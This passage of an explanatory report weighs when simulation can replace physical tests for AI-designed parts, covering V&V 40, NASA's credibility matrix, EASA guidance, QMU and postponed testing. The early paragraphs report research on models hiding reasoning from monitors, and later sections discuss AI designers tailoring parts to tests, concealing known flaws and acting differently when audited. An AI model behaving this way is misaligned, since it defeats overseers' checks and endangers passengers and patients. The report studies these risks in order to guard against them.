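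凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

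In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models become more intelligent, but acknowledges that its two measures are imperfect. Even the reasoning a model writes down can be hard to follow. Techno 之王 reports in *人类，越来越难理解AI* (2026) that Bronson Schoen, whose job at Apollo Research is to read models' reasoning, found that some models had developed odd uses of words such as "illusions" and "vantage". Schoen estimated that the meaning was unclear about two thirds of the time.

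All of this evidence comes from software, mathematics and text, and none of it documents an AI system concealing a flaw in a physical design. The coding results do make it seem likely that an AI would tailor parts to pass the tests, because a company that trains an AI designer on simulated load tests would be using the same kind of reward. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI would hide a flaw it knew about in a bracket or a drug.

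### Is checking easier than making?

If checking a design were always much easier than making one, regulators could let AI systems design freely and reject the bad results. Some tasks are like this. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that checking is generally not easy. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, expects that if he researched any one of the products in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in some way that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. He thinks delegating work to AI will go wrong in the same way, because people who don't know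 what to look for can't tell whether they have received it.

He adds the example of a product that 100 workers build together and that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails, a worker who made one connector may be unable to tell whether that connector was to blame. Investigators of the Taurus XL were in much the same position after the first loss.

People who replied to Wentworth raised several objections. One said that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features the buyer had not appreciated. Another pointed out that a reviewer who cannot follow a piece of work can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the only dangerous flaws are in work the reviewer wrongly believes to be sound. A third thought a sensible client would give an untrusted AI only tasks whose results are easy to check. But one person suggested that a physical object such as an air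 conditioner may be much harder to validate than a mathematical proof, which counts against relaxing tests.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, suggests using a second AI model to make checking easier. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if the second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily. This should work even better for hardware. If the second model predicts that one junction of a bracket will crack, engineers can load that junction and see whether it does.

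The disagreement is partly about which property someone has to check. Anyone can confirm that a bracket holds a certain weight today by hanging the weight from it. Confirming that it will hold for twenty years in every condition it meets would mean checking thousands of situations, most of which nobody will try. Certification depends largely on claims of the second kind, so Wentworth's pessimism seems closer to the truth for finished designs. But a regulator, unlike a shopper, can refuse any design that arrives without convincing evidence and make the manufacturer come back with one that is easier to check. A second model can make a real flaw easy to confirm, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that the design is sound.

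### The riskiest relaxations

Some test waivers, such as skipping a repeat test of an unchanged bracket, give a designer little opportunity to get approval for a design that is dishonest or fitted to the tests. Three other practices give much more opportunity.

A fixed, published list of tests is one of them. Companies need to know what standard they must meet, and secret standards would be unfair. But the list becomes a problem when it also fixes the exact test conditions. A requirement that a car pass a set driving cycle in a laboratory is much easier to game than a requirement that a wing carry ultimate load, because the cycle stands in for all the ways people drive, while the wing test directly checks the ability that matters.

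Approval by simulation alone is riskier still. A laboratory test takes time and money, and someone else usually sees the result, but an AI designer can run a simulator thousands of times before submitting anything and discard every design that fails. If it has the regulator's own simulator, it can get the official result before submitting. Simulation also checks only the design, so it cannot detect weak metal in the finished part.

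The third practice is to let one AI system both design a part and check it. If 1% of its designs have a serious flaw, an independent checker that catches 90% of those will let through one flawed design in every 1,000 designs. If the system checks its own work and overlooks most flaws for the same reason it made them, it might catch only 10% and let through nine. If it is concealing a flaw, its approval is no evidence that the part is safe.

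In November 2026 the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said the agency was looking at AI for a range of uses. *Bedford: FAA Exploring AI for Space Launches, Certification* (Daleo, 2026) reports that these include helping to certify novel aircraft such as electric air taxis. Using AI to search thousands of pages could give officials more time to examine the design. But if the manufacturer and the FAA used the same supplier's model to judge whether a part was safe, the FAA could repeat the designer's mistake. Regulators should therefore ask which models a manufacturer used and choose a different one for their own review.

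### Tests the designer cannot predict

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA changed how it tested cars. In a one-page letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests in any conditions that drivers might reasonably encounter, but did not specify which. *VW cheating scandal prompts EPA to road-test all diesels* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the EPA would also measure emissions on the road, with help from regulators in California and Canada.

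The letter is a good model for AI-designed components. A regulator can publish the range of conditions and the standard for passing, then draw the exact tests at random once the design is final. For the bracket with 1,000 combinations, the laboratory might keep 30 published tests and draw 30 more from the remaining 970. A flaw that affects 50 of those 970 would go undetected about 20% of the time, instead of always. If the laboratory drew all 60 tests at random, the figure would return to 4%.

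However, random tests are likely to miss a very narrow flaw. If the bracket fails in only one of the 1,000 combinations, 60 random tests miss it 94% of the time. Random tests limit how large a concealed flaw can be, but engineers still have to choose some tests deliberately to cover rare conditions where a failure would be deadly.

The component should also be unable to distinguish a test from normal use. A metal bracket has no sensors, so it cannot. A flight computer receives enough data that it might, so its testers should use recordings from real flights and replace laboratory signals that never occur in the air. The AI designer may also respond to being tested. An audit like the one Ma and Zhao propose, which measures the designs a model picks, could mislead if the model detects the audit and designs more carefully. Engineers can avoid this by auditing a random sample of real design jobs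 after the model has finished them.

### Independent reviewers and simpler designs

A second AI model makes a better reviewer if it comes from another supplier and is rewarded for finding flaws that engineers later confirm. It should see the design and the requirements before the designer's explanation, because the explanation might lead it to look in the wrong places. Human specialists should also review the most dangerous parts, in case both models overlook the same flaw.

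Engineers can measure how well a reviewer finds flaws by planting known ones in a set of designs. A reviewer that finds 45 out of 50 catches about 90% of flaws of those kinds. This test is useful for comparing reviewers, but it probably overstates how well they all find concealed flaws, which may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

Simpler designs have fewer places to check. Engineers can calculate the stress in a straight arm with one formula, but a bracket with five curved branches has junctions that they can assess only by simulation. A manufacturer could tell its AI designer to use only shapes and joints with a long test history, and could reject any feature that its engineers cannot explain. The part would be heavier. That may be unacceptable on a balloon telescope with a strict mass limit, but an airliner can often carry an extra hundred grams for a bracket that people understand.

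### Teardown, field measurement and what tests miss

In a teardown, engineers cut up a finished part and compare it with its drawing and certificates. They can weigh it, look for pores and cracks, and break samples of the metal, but they cannot tell whether the drawing itself is sound. Because a part cannot fly after a teardown, someone outside the factory has to pick the parts at random from the production line.

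Field measurement finds problems that depend on real use. For an aircraft bracket, this could mean fitting strain sensors on a few aircraft and inspecting for cracks after the first year. Field measurements of only three cars exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but hundreds of thousands of its diesels were already on the road. Releasing a product gradually would help with pollution, which builds up over time, but not with a joint like the one in the Taurus XL's fairing, which has to work once and gives no warning before it fails.

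Physical tests do not always expose deception. For example, Volkswagen's rigged diesel cars passed emissions tests for years. Short tests also miss slow-growing cracks and delayed side effects, whether the designer overlooked the problem or hid it. But a physical test offers one protection that no simulation can, because the designer cannot alter how metal bends or how a patient reacts. That protection is strongest when someone else chooses the specimen and conditions and records the result.

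## Weighing credibility, margins and consequences

No manufacturer has the resources for random sampling, teardowns, independent reviewers and field measurements for every part. For each test, someone has to decide whether a model's prediction is good enough to replace it. The decision depends partly on how accurate the model is and what happens if it is wrong.

### The steps of V&V 40

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 (for verification and validation), a procedure for such decisions. It resembles the FDA's seven steps for AI evidence. ASME, which now calls it VVUQ 40, wrote it for medical devices but also lists it for the car industry and advanced manufacturing (ASME, 2026).

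ASME's worked example is the tibial tray, the metal plate that caps the shinbone in an artificial knee. Trays come in several sizes, and the manufacturer wants to fatigue-test only the weakest, so the question of interest is which size that is. The context of use describes how the model helps answer that question. Here, a simulation ranks the sizes, and the laboratory tests the one ranked weakest.

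*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the manufacturer next rates the risk of relying on the model. This risk combines the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. If the simulation alone determines which tray to test, its influence is high. If it picks the wrong one, a weaker size goes on sale untested, and a patient may need a second operation.

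A riskier model needs more evidence, and the manufacturer decides in advance how much. The first kind of evidence is verification. Engineers run the software on a problem with a known exact answer, using smaller and smaller elements. If the error should shrink with the square of the element size, halving that size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably has a bug. The engineers then refine the model of the tray and check that further refinement barely changes the result.

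Validation involves loading real trays and comparing the measured strains with the predictions. Agreement is weak evidence if the uncertainty is large, since a prediction of 100 that could be off by 40 may match a measurement of 100 by chance. Viceconti and colleagues add that a more complex model is not necessarily more credible, because it needs more inputs and some may be poorly known.

The manufacturer also has to show that the validation is relevant to the context of use, which V&V 40 calls applicability. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a hip implant. Engineers might validate a model by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, then use it to predict how living bone will change around the implant in many patients. Even if the model closely matches the bench measurements, much of that prediction remains unproven.

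If the evidence falls short, the manufacturer can redefine the context of use, according to a presentation hosted by IMAG, a group of US government agencies. The tray maker could reduce the model's influence by testing the two worst-ranked sizes instead of one. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of simulated heart valves, explains that the severity of a wrong answer would stay the same because it is independent of the context of use.

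V&V 40 leaves the acceptable error to engineering judgement, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether an 8% error is small enough.

### NASA's matrix

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) arranges the same two ratings in a matrix. NASA first developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
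|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red box is a clear candidate for meeting all 43 of the standard's requirements. For a model in a yellow box, project managers and NASA's technical authority decide how many apply. For a model in a green box, there is no pressing reason to apply them.

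Influence depends on what else the engineers know. It is 5 if they have only the model, and 4 if they also have plenty of test data from similar systems in similar conditions. It can fall to 3 if a second credible model supports those data. To reach 2, they need at least limited test data from the real system. So if a failure would be catastrophic, the engineers can move the model out of the red only by testing the real system, not by running more simulations or more tests of similar parts.

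Engineers may still rely on a model in a red box, but they need strong evidence. NASA grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on several factors. For validation, level 2 requires good agreement with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires such data over the system's full range of operation. Each project sets the levels it needs. NASA advises against combining the grades, so excellent verification cannot make up for poor validation.

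NASA sometimes lets engineers validate a surrogate model against a more detailed simulation, which the FAA's guidance on seats does not allow. But a surrogate with no other validation would fall short of level 3. NASA (2025) has revised the accompanying handbook to explain how to apply the standard to AI models.

### A cabin bracket and an engine mount

Suppose an AI system designs a branching titanium part. The manufacturer could use it to hold up a curtain rail in an airliner's cabin or, in a larger size, to attach an engine. Either way, the question is whether the part will carry ultimate load. The manufacturer has not tested the new part, but it has a simulation and results from load tests on forty earlier titanium brackets with similar branches.

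If the cabin bracket breaks, the rail falls and someone may need first aid, which is a minor consequence on NASA's scale. The forty tests reduce the model's influence to 4, so the box is yellow. The manufacturer might require that the calculated stress changes by less than 5% when engineers refine the model, and that the simulation predicted the forty breaking loads to within 10%. It also checks that the new branches' thicknesses are within the range it has tested.

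Suppose the part meets these goals with a predicted margin of 0.3. If the prediction is 10% too high, the true strength is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18 times the required load. The manufacturer could reasonably ask to skip the load test. Its case is stronger if the forty brackets were also the AI system's top-ranked designs, because prediction errors can be much larger on those than on ordinary designs.

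If the engine mount breaks, the aircraft may lose an engine and people may die. The forty tests took place at room temperature without vibration, so they don't count as tests in similar conditions. The model's influence is therefore 5, and the box is red. The manufacturer should load a real mount to its ultimate load and test it under vibration and heat. The simulation is still useful for choosing the three most severe of perhaps a dozen load cases for the laboratory to test.

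The manufacturer can also make a failure less harmful by changing the design. If a second mount could hold the engine after the first one failed, mechanics might find the broken mount before anyone was hurt. But the two mounts should not share a flaw, and an optimiser that minimises weight may remove the second one as unnecessary.

### EASA's unfinished memo

European regulators have no such matrix for aircraft structures. EASA's draft memo *Modelling & Simulation* (CM-S-014, 2020) lists six topics for manufacturers to address, to be weighed "case by case": verification, validation, errors and uncertainties, extrapolation, experience, and record keeping.

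For AI design, EASA's most useful advice is about extrapolation. If the new design is within the range of conditions already tested, the manufacturer can rely on the validated model. If the design is entirely outside that range, as when a composite structure replaces a metal one, the model needs new validation, typically with more tests. EASA considers partial overlap the most difficult case because people have to judge how similar two designs are. It also warns that many minor changes can add up.

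EASA suggests that a manufacturer could set a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum allowable strain, above which it would consider more tests. Most optimised parts would exceed this threshold, but the manufacturer could constrain the optimiser to stay below it. In simple tension, staying below 80% takes 25% more metal and leaves a margin of 0.25, which would barely cover the average selection tax of 0.24 in the earlier example with a million equally good candidates.

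The draft also warns that inexperienced analysts can easily produce results that only seem correct. EASA therefore expects a manufacturer to show that its staff can use the software and interpret the results. A company that lets a language-model agent run its stress analysis would still need engineers with those skills.

Public consultation on the memo closed in August 2020, but EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed it as under review in December 2025. Industry guidance does not fill the gap, because SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) excludes structures.

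### When good models make a bad chain

All of these procedures rate one model at a time, but engineers often connect several, with one predicting loads, the next stresses and a third crack growth. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a set of credible models may not be credible as a whole. Car manufacturers and their suppliers, where several of the researchers work, regularly combine models from different companies.

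Small errors can accumulate along a chain of models. If each of five models overestimates its output by 5% and passes the error on in proportion, the final result is about 28% too high (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28), even though each model might meet a 10% error limit. Models can also interact in ways that do not appear when engineers check them separately.

Barbedienne and colleagues also complain that credibility ratings rely largely on model developers' reports about their own work. This is a serious weakness when a customer cannot inspect a supplier's model, and it would be worse if an AI system wrote the report.

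They reviewed several ways to measure how much each model affects the final result and found none adequate. They suggest replacing one model at a time with a simpler or deliberately degraded version to see how much the result changes. This would show which models matter most, but not whether the original chain of models gives the right result. Checking that requires measurements of the complete system, which are often unavailable early in a project. A manufacturer that can't run every test should therefore be more reluctant to drop the test of the whole assembly than a test of one part.

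### Comparing margin with uncertainty

Some products cannot go through a full test. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but the directors of three national laboratories still report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether nuclear tests need to resume. They draw on simulations, experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, records of past tests, and the judgement of weapons designers.

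In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the stockpile, had endorsed it as the principal method for assessing weapons without nuclear tests. For each critical stage of a weapon's operation, engineers calculate

M / U

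where M is the margin between the expected performance and the point of failure, and U is the total uncertainty in both.

In an example from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, an electrical component needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and its circuit supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3. At a ratio of 1, the component would have just enough voltage if its need were at the top of its range and the supply at the bottom.

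The ratio can reveal a danger that a fixed safety factor does not. The circuit supplies 1.5 times the voltage the component needs, the usual factor for aircraft structures. If the two uncertainties were 25 and 30 volts, the factor would still be 1.5, but M/U would fall to 50/55, or about 0.9.

Engineers have to agree on how to combine the uncertainties. If the 5 and 10 volts describe independent random variation, the usual formula gives √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 volts, and the ratio rises to 4.5 although the component hasn't changed. The ratio also covers only the uncertainties that someone has included. An AI system told to maximise M/U would tend to find designs whose uncertainty its model underestimates.

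Congress asked for an independent review of the method, which the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published as *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The council called QMU "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. But it found that the laboratories had not identified all the critical stages and margins, had documented too little of their work and had used inconsistent definitions. The method also depended on keeping skilled weapons designers. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead in the 2007 assessment, the one they assumed was most important.

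### A warhead that nobody had tested

The NNSA worried that repeated refurbishment would gradually move old warheads away from the designs that had passed nuclear tests. It proposed a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, based on tested weapons but not identical to any of them. Designers could relax the limits on size and weight to allow larger margins, which might make up for the greater uncertainty. In 2007 the agency chose one of two competing designs.

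JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the QMU method in 2004. In September 2007 it concluded that certification of the new warhead was not yet assured. It wanted more work on how the design might fail and on the effects of new manufacturing processes.

The National Research Council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if it was "close" enough to tested designs. The Council told them to look for ways to measure closeness and to justify their use of old test results. It also called for more peer review and experiments.

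Congress refused to fund the warhead for 2008. It asked for a new nuclear strategy first, so the decision did not settle the technical dispute. But Congress also provided $15 million to address gaps in the certification process.

The two reviews are compatible, since a method can be sound in principle but not yet ready for a particular design. Both also assume an archive of full tests on related weapons. The manufacturer of an AI-designed part with an unfamiliar shape has no such archive, but unlike the laboratories, it can usually run the test. One sensible approach, suggested by the warhead proposal, is to ask the designer for a larger margin instead of the lowest possible weight.

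### Fifty-nine simulated accidents

Nuclear engineers cannot break the main coolant pipe of a working power reactor to see how hot the fuel gets, so they simulate the accident. Many inputs are uncertain, such as how fast a valve opens and how well the fuel conducts heat. A common method is to run the simulation 59 times, each time drawing every input at random from its likely range, and take the highest temperature.

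The number comes from the same calculation as the sample sizes for allowables. The chance that one run misses the hottest 5% of possible results is 0.95, so the chance that all 59 miss it is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the highest of the 59 temperatures is above at least 95% of the results the model could produce. With 58 runs, the chance that they all miss the top 5% of results is 5.1%, just above the 5% allowed. The method requires 59 runs whether the model has five uncertain inputs or fifty.

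However, all 59 runs use the same equations, so adding more runs would not correct for an effect the equations leave out. American rules limit the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to about 1,204°C. If the hottest run reaches 1,150°C but the model leaves out an effect that would add 80°C, the true temperature would be 1,230°C, which is above the limit.

Schaefer, Romero and colleagues use a die to explain the difference between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to missing information in *Approaches for Quantifying Uncertainties in Computational Modeling for Aerospace Applications*. The result of a roll is a matter of chance, but once the die is sitting covered on a table, its value is fixed and only more information can reveal it. An error in a model's equations is like the covered die. Engineers look for such errors by comparing the model with experiments, often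 in smaller versions of the reactor's systems. ASME has a separate standard for judging how far results from these smaller test facilities apply to the full-size plant.

An AI designer could also misuse the 59 runs. A design with a 10% chance of exceeding the limit in each run would pass all 59 only 0.2% of the time (0.9⁵⁹), but if the AI system tries 1,000 such designs, there is about an 86% chance that at least one passes. Engineers can prevent this with little extra computation by running the chosen design another 59 times with fresh random inputs. They would still need experiments to find an error in the simulation model.

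### Postponing a test until after release

A manufacturer can sometimes release a product before finishing its tests. Section 25.571 of the US aviation regulations allows this for the full-scale fatigue test, in which a rig repeatedly bends an airframe to simulate years of flights. Until the test is complete, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated, so a crack should appear in the laboratory well before it appears in the fleet. If the rig has simulated 20,000 flights, for example, the limit is 10,000.

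This precedent would suit AI-designed parts that wear out slowly. It postpones only the end of the test, so there is always some test evidence about wear the fleet has not yet reached. Relying on service experience alone is riskier, because the first failure may happen with passengers on board.

Regulators can contain a problem in several ways if someone recognises the danger in time. EASA (2026) lists examples involving flutter, a dangerous vibration in which the airflow and the moving structure reinforce each other. The authorities limited the speed of some aircraft, ordered inspections for a missing pin on others, and had a spring replaced.

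Inspections work if the damage grows slowly enough. Suppose a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a break. If mechanics inspect the part every 6,000 flights, they get at least three chances to find the crack. If each inspection finds 90% of cracks and the errors are independent, they miss at most 0.1%. If the crack takes only 2,000 flights to grow, the chance that an inspection falls within that period is one in three, and mechanics find only about 30% of cracks. In an AI-designed part with thin branches, the growth time could easily drop from 20,000 flights to 2,000.

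A limited release also has to expand slowly enough for harm to appear before the part is in wide use. If cracks take two years to become visible and the manufacturer expands the release from 20 aircraft to 2,000 in one year, all 2,000 will have the part before anyone sees the first crack.

Some harm is hard to detect even when it is common. Suppose a drug raises the yearly number of heart attacks from 10 to 11 per 1,000 patients. If a million people took it, it would cause 1,000 heart attacks a year, but individual doctors would not notice. A one-year comparison would need about 160,000 patients taking the drug and as many not taking it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

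A recall does not help if the harm is irreversible. A manufacturer can replace a cabin bracket overnight, but replacing a hip implant takes another operation. Even an easy recall requires good records. If an AI system designed a thousand different brackets, the manufacturer has to know where each one is, which version of the system produced it, and from which requirements.

### When fewer tests are safer

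Physical testing can delay products that would have saved lives, and the tests themselves can be dangerous. The G650 crash killed four people during a flight test. According to a NAFEMS conference programme, models can assess some aspects of a medical device's performance without exposing patients to harm. Some tests, including many animal tests, also predict poorly.

A rough calculation can combine these arguments. A test is worth running if

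p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the design has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the test would reveal it, and H is the harm the flaw would do before anyone discovered it in service. C is the total burden of the test, including financial cost, delay and danger to the people involved.

For the engine mount, suppose the chance of a fatal flaw (p) is 1%, the chance that the test finds it (d) is 80%, and a crash would kill 150 people. The test then prevents 1.2 deaths on average, while delaying a slightly lighter mount by a few weeks would cause no deaths. For the curtain-rail bracket, the same test prevents far less than one bruise on average. Passengers would be safer if the laboratory spent the money for the bracket test on testing the mount for vibration.

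Medicines are harder to judge. Suppose a treatment for a fatal disease would save 1,000 lives a year, and another safety test would take six months. If the treatment is certain to work, the delay would result in 500 more deaths from the disease. If it has only a 40% chance of working, which was the Phase 2 success rate for AI-discovered drugs, the expected number falls to 200. Suppose also that the drug has a 10% chance of a serious hidden danger, which the test would find half the time. The test is then worth the delay only if the danger would kill more than 4,000 people before doctors noticed it. In such a case, it could be right to release the drug to a limited group and continue the test.

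These figures are invented. A company that wants to skip a test has good reason to choose a low value for p. It may also gain from an early release while passengers or patients bear most of the risk. Liability partly corrects this, because a company that skipped a test may have to explain the decision in court and pay damages. But with an AI-designed part, the manufacturer, the supplier of the AI system and the regulator that waived the test could each blame the others. The manufacturer should therefore record who accepted the model's prediction and why.

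The harm can also be much larger than that from one failure. A flaw that an AI system repeats across its designs may be present in hundreds of aircraft, perhaps from several manufacturers, and regulators might have to ground them all at once. For the first test of a new AI designer, H should include every product likely to share the flaw.

The calculation is least reliable for flaws nobody has imagined, because no one can estimate p or d for them, yet tests often reveal such flaws. EASA's *Additional information and links* (2026) quotes guidance that engineers should find out why whenever a test and an analysis disagree. They will never see such a disagreement if they skip every test the model predicts the part will pass.
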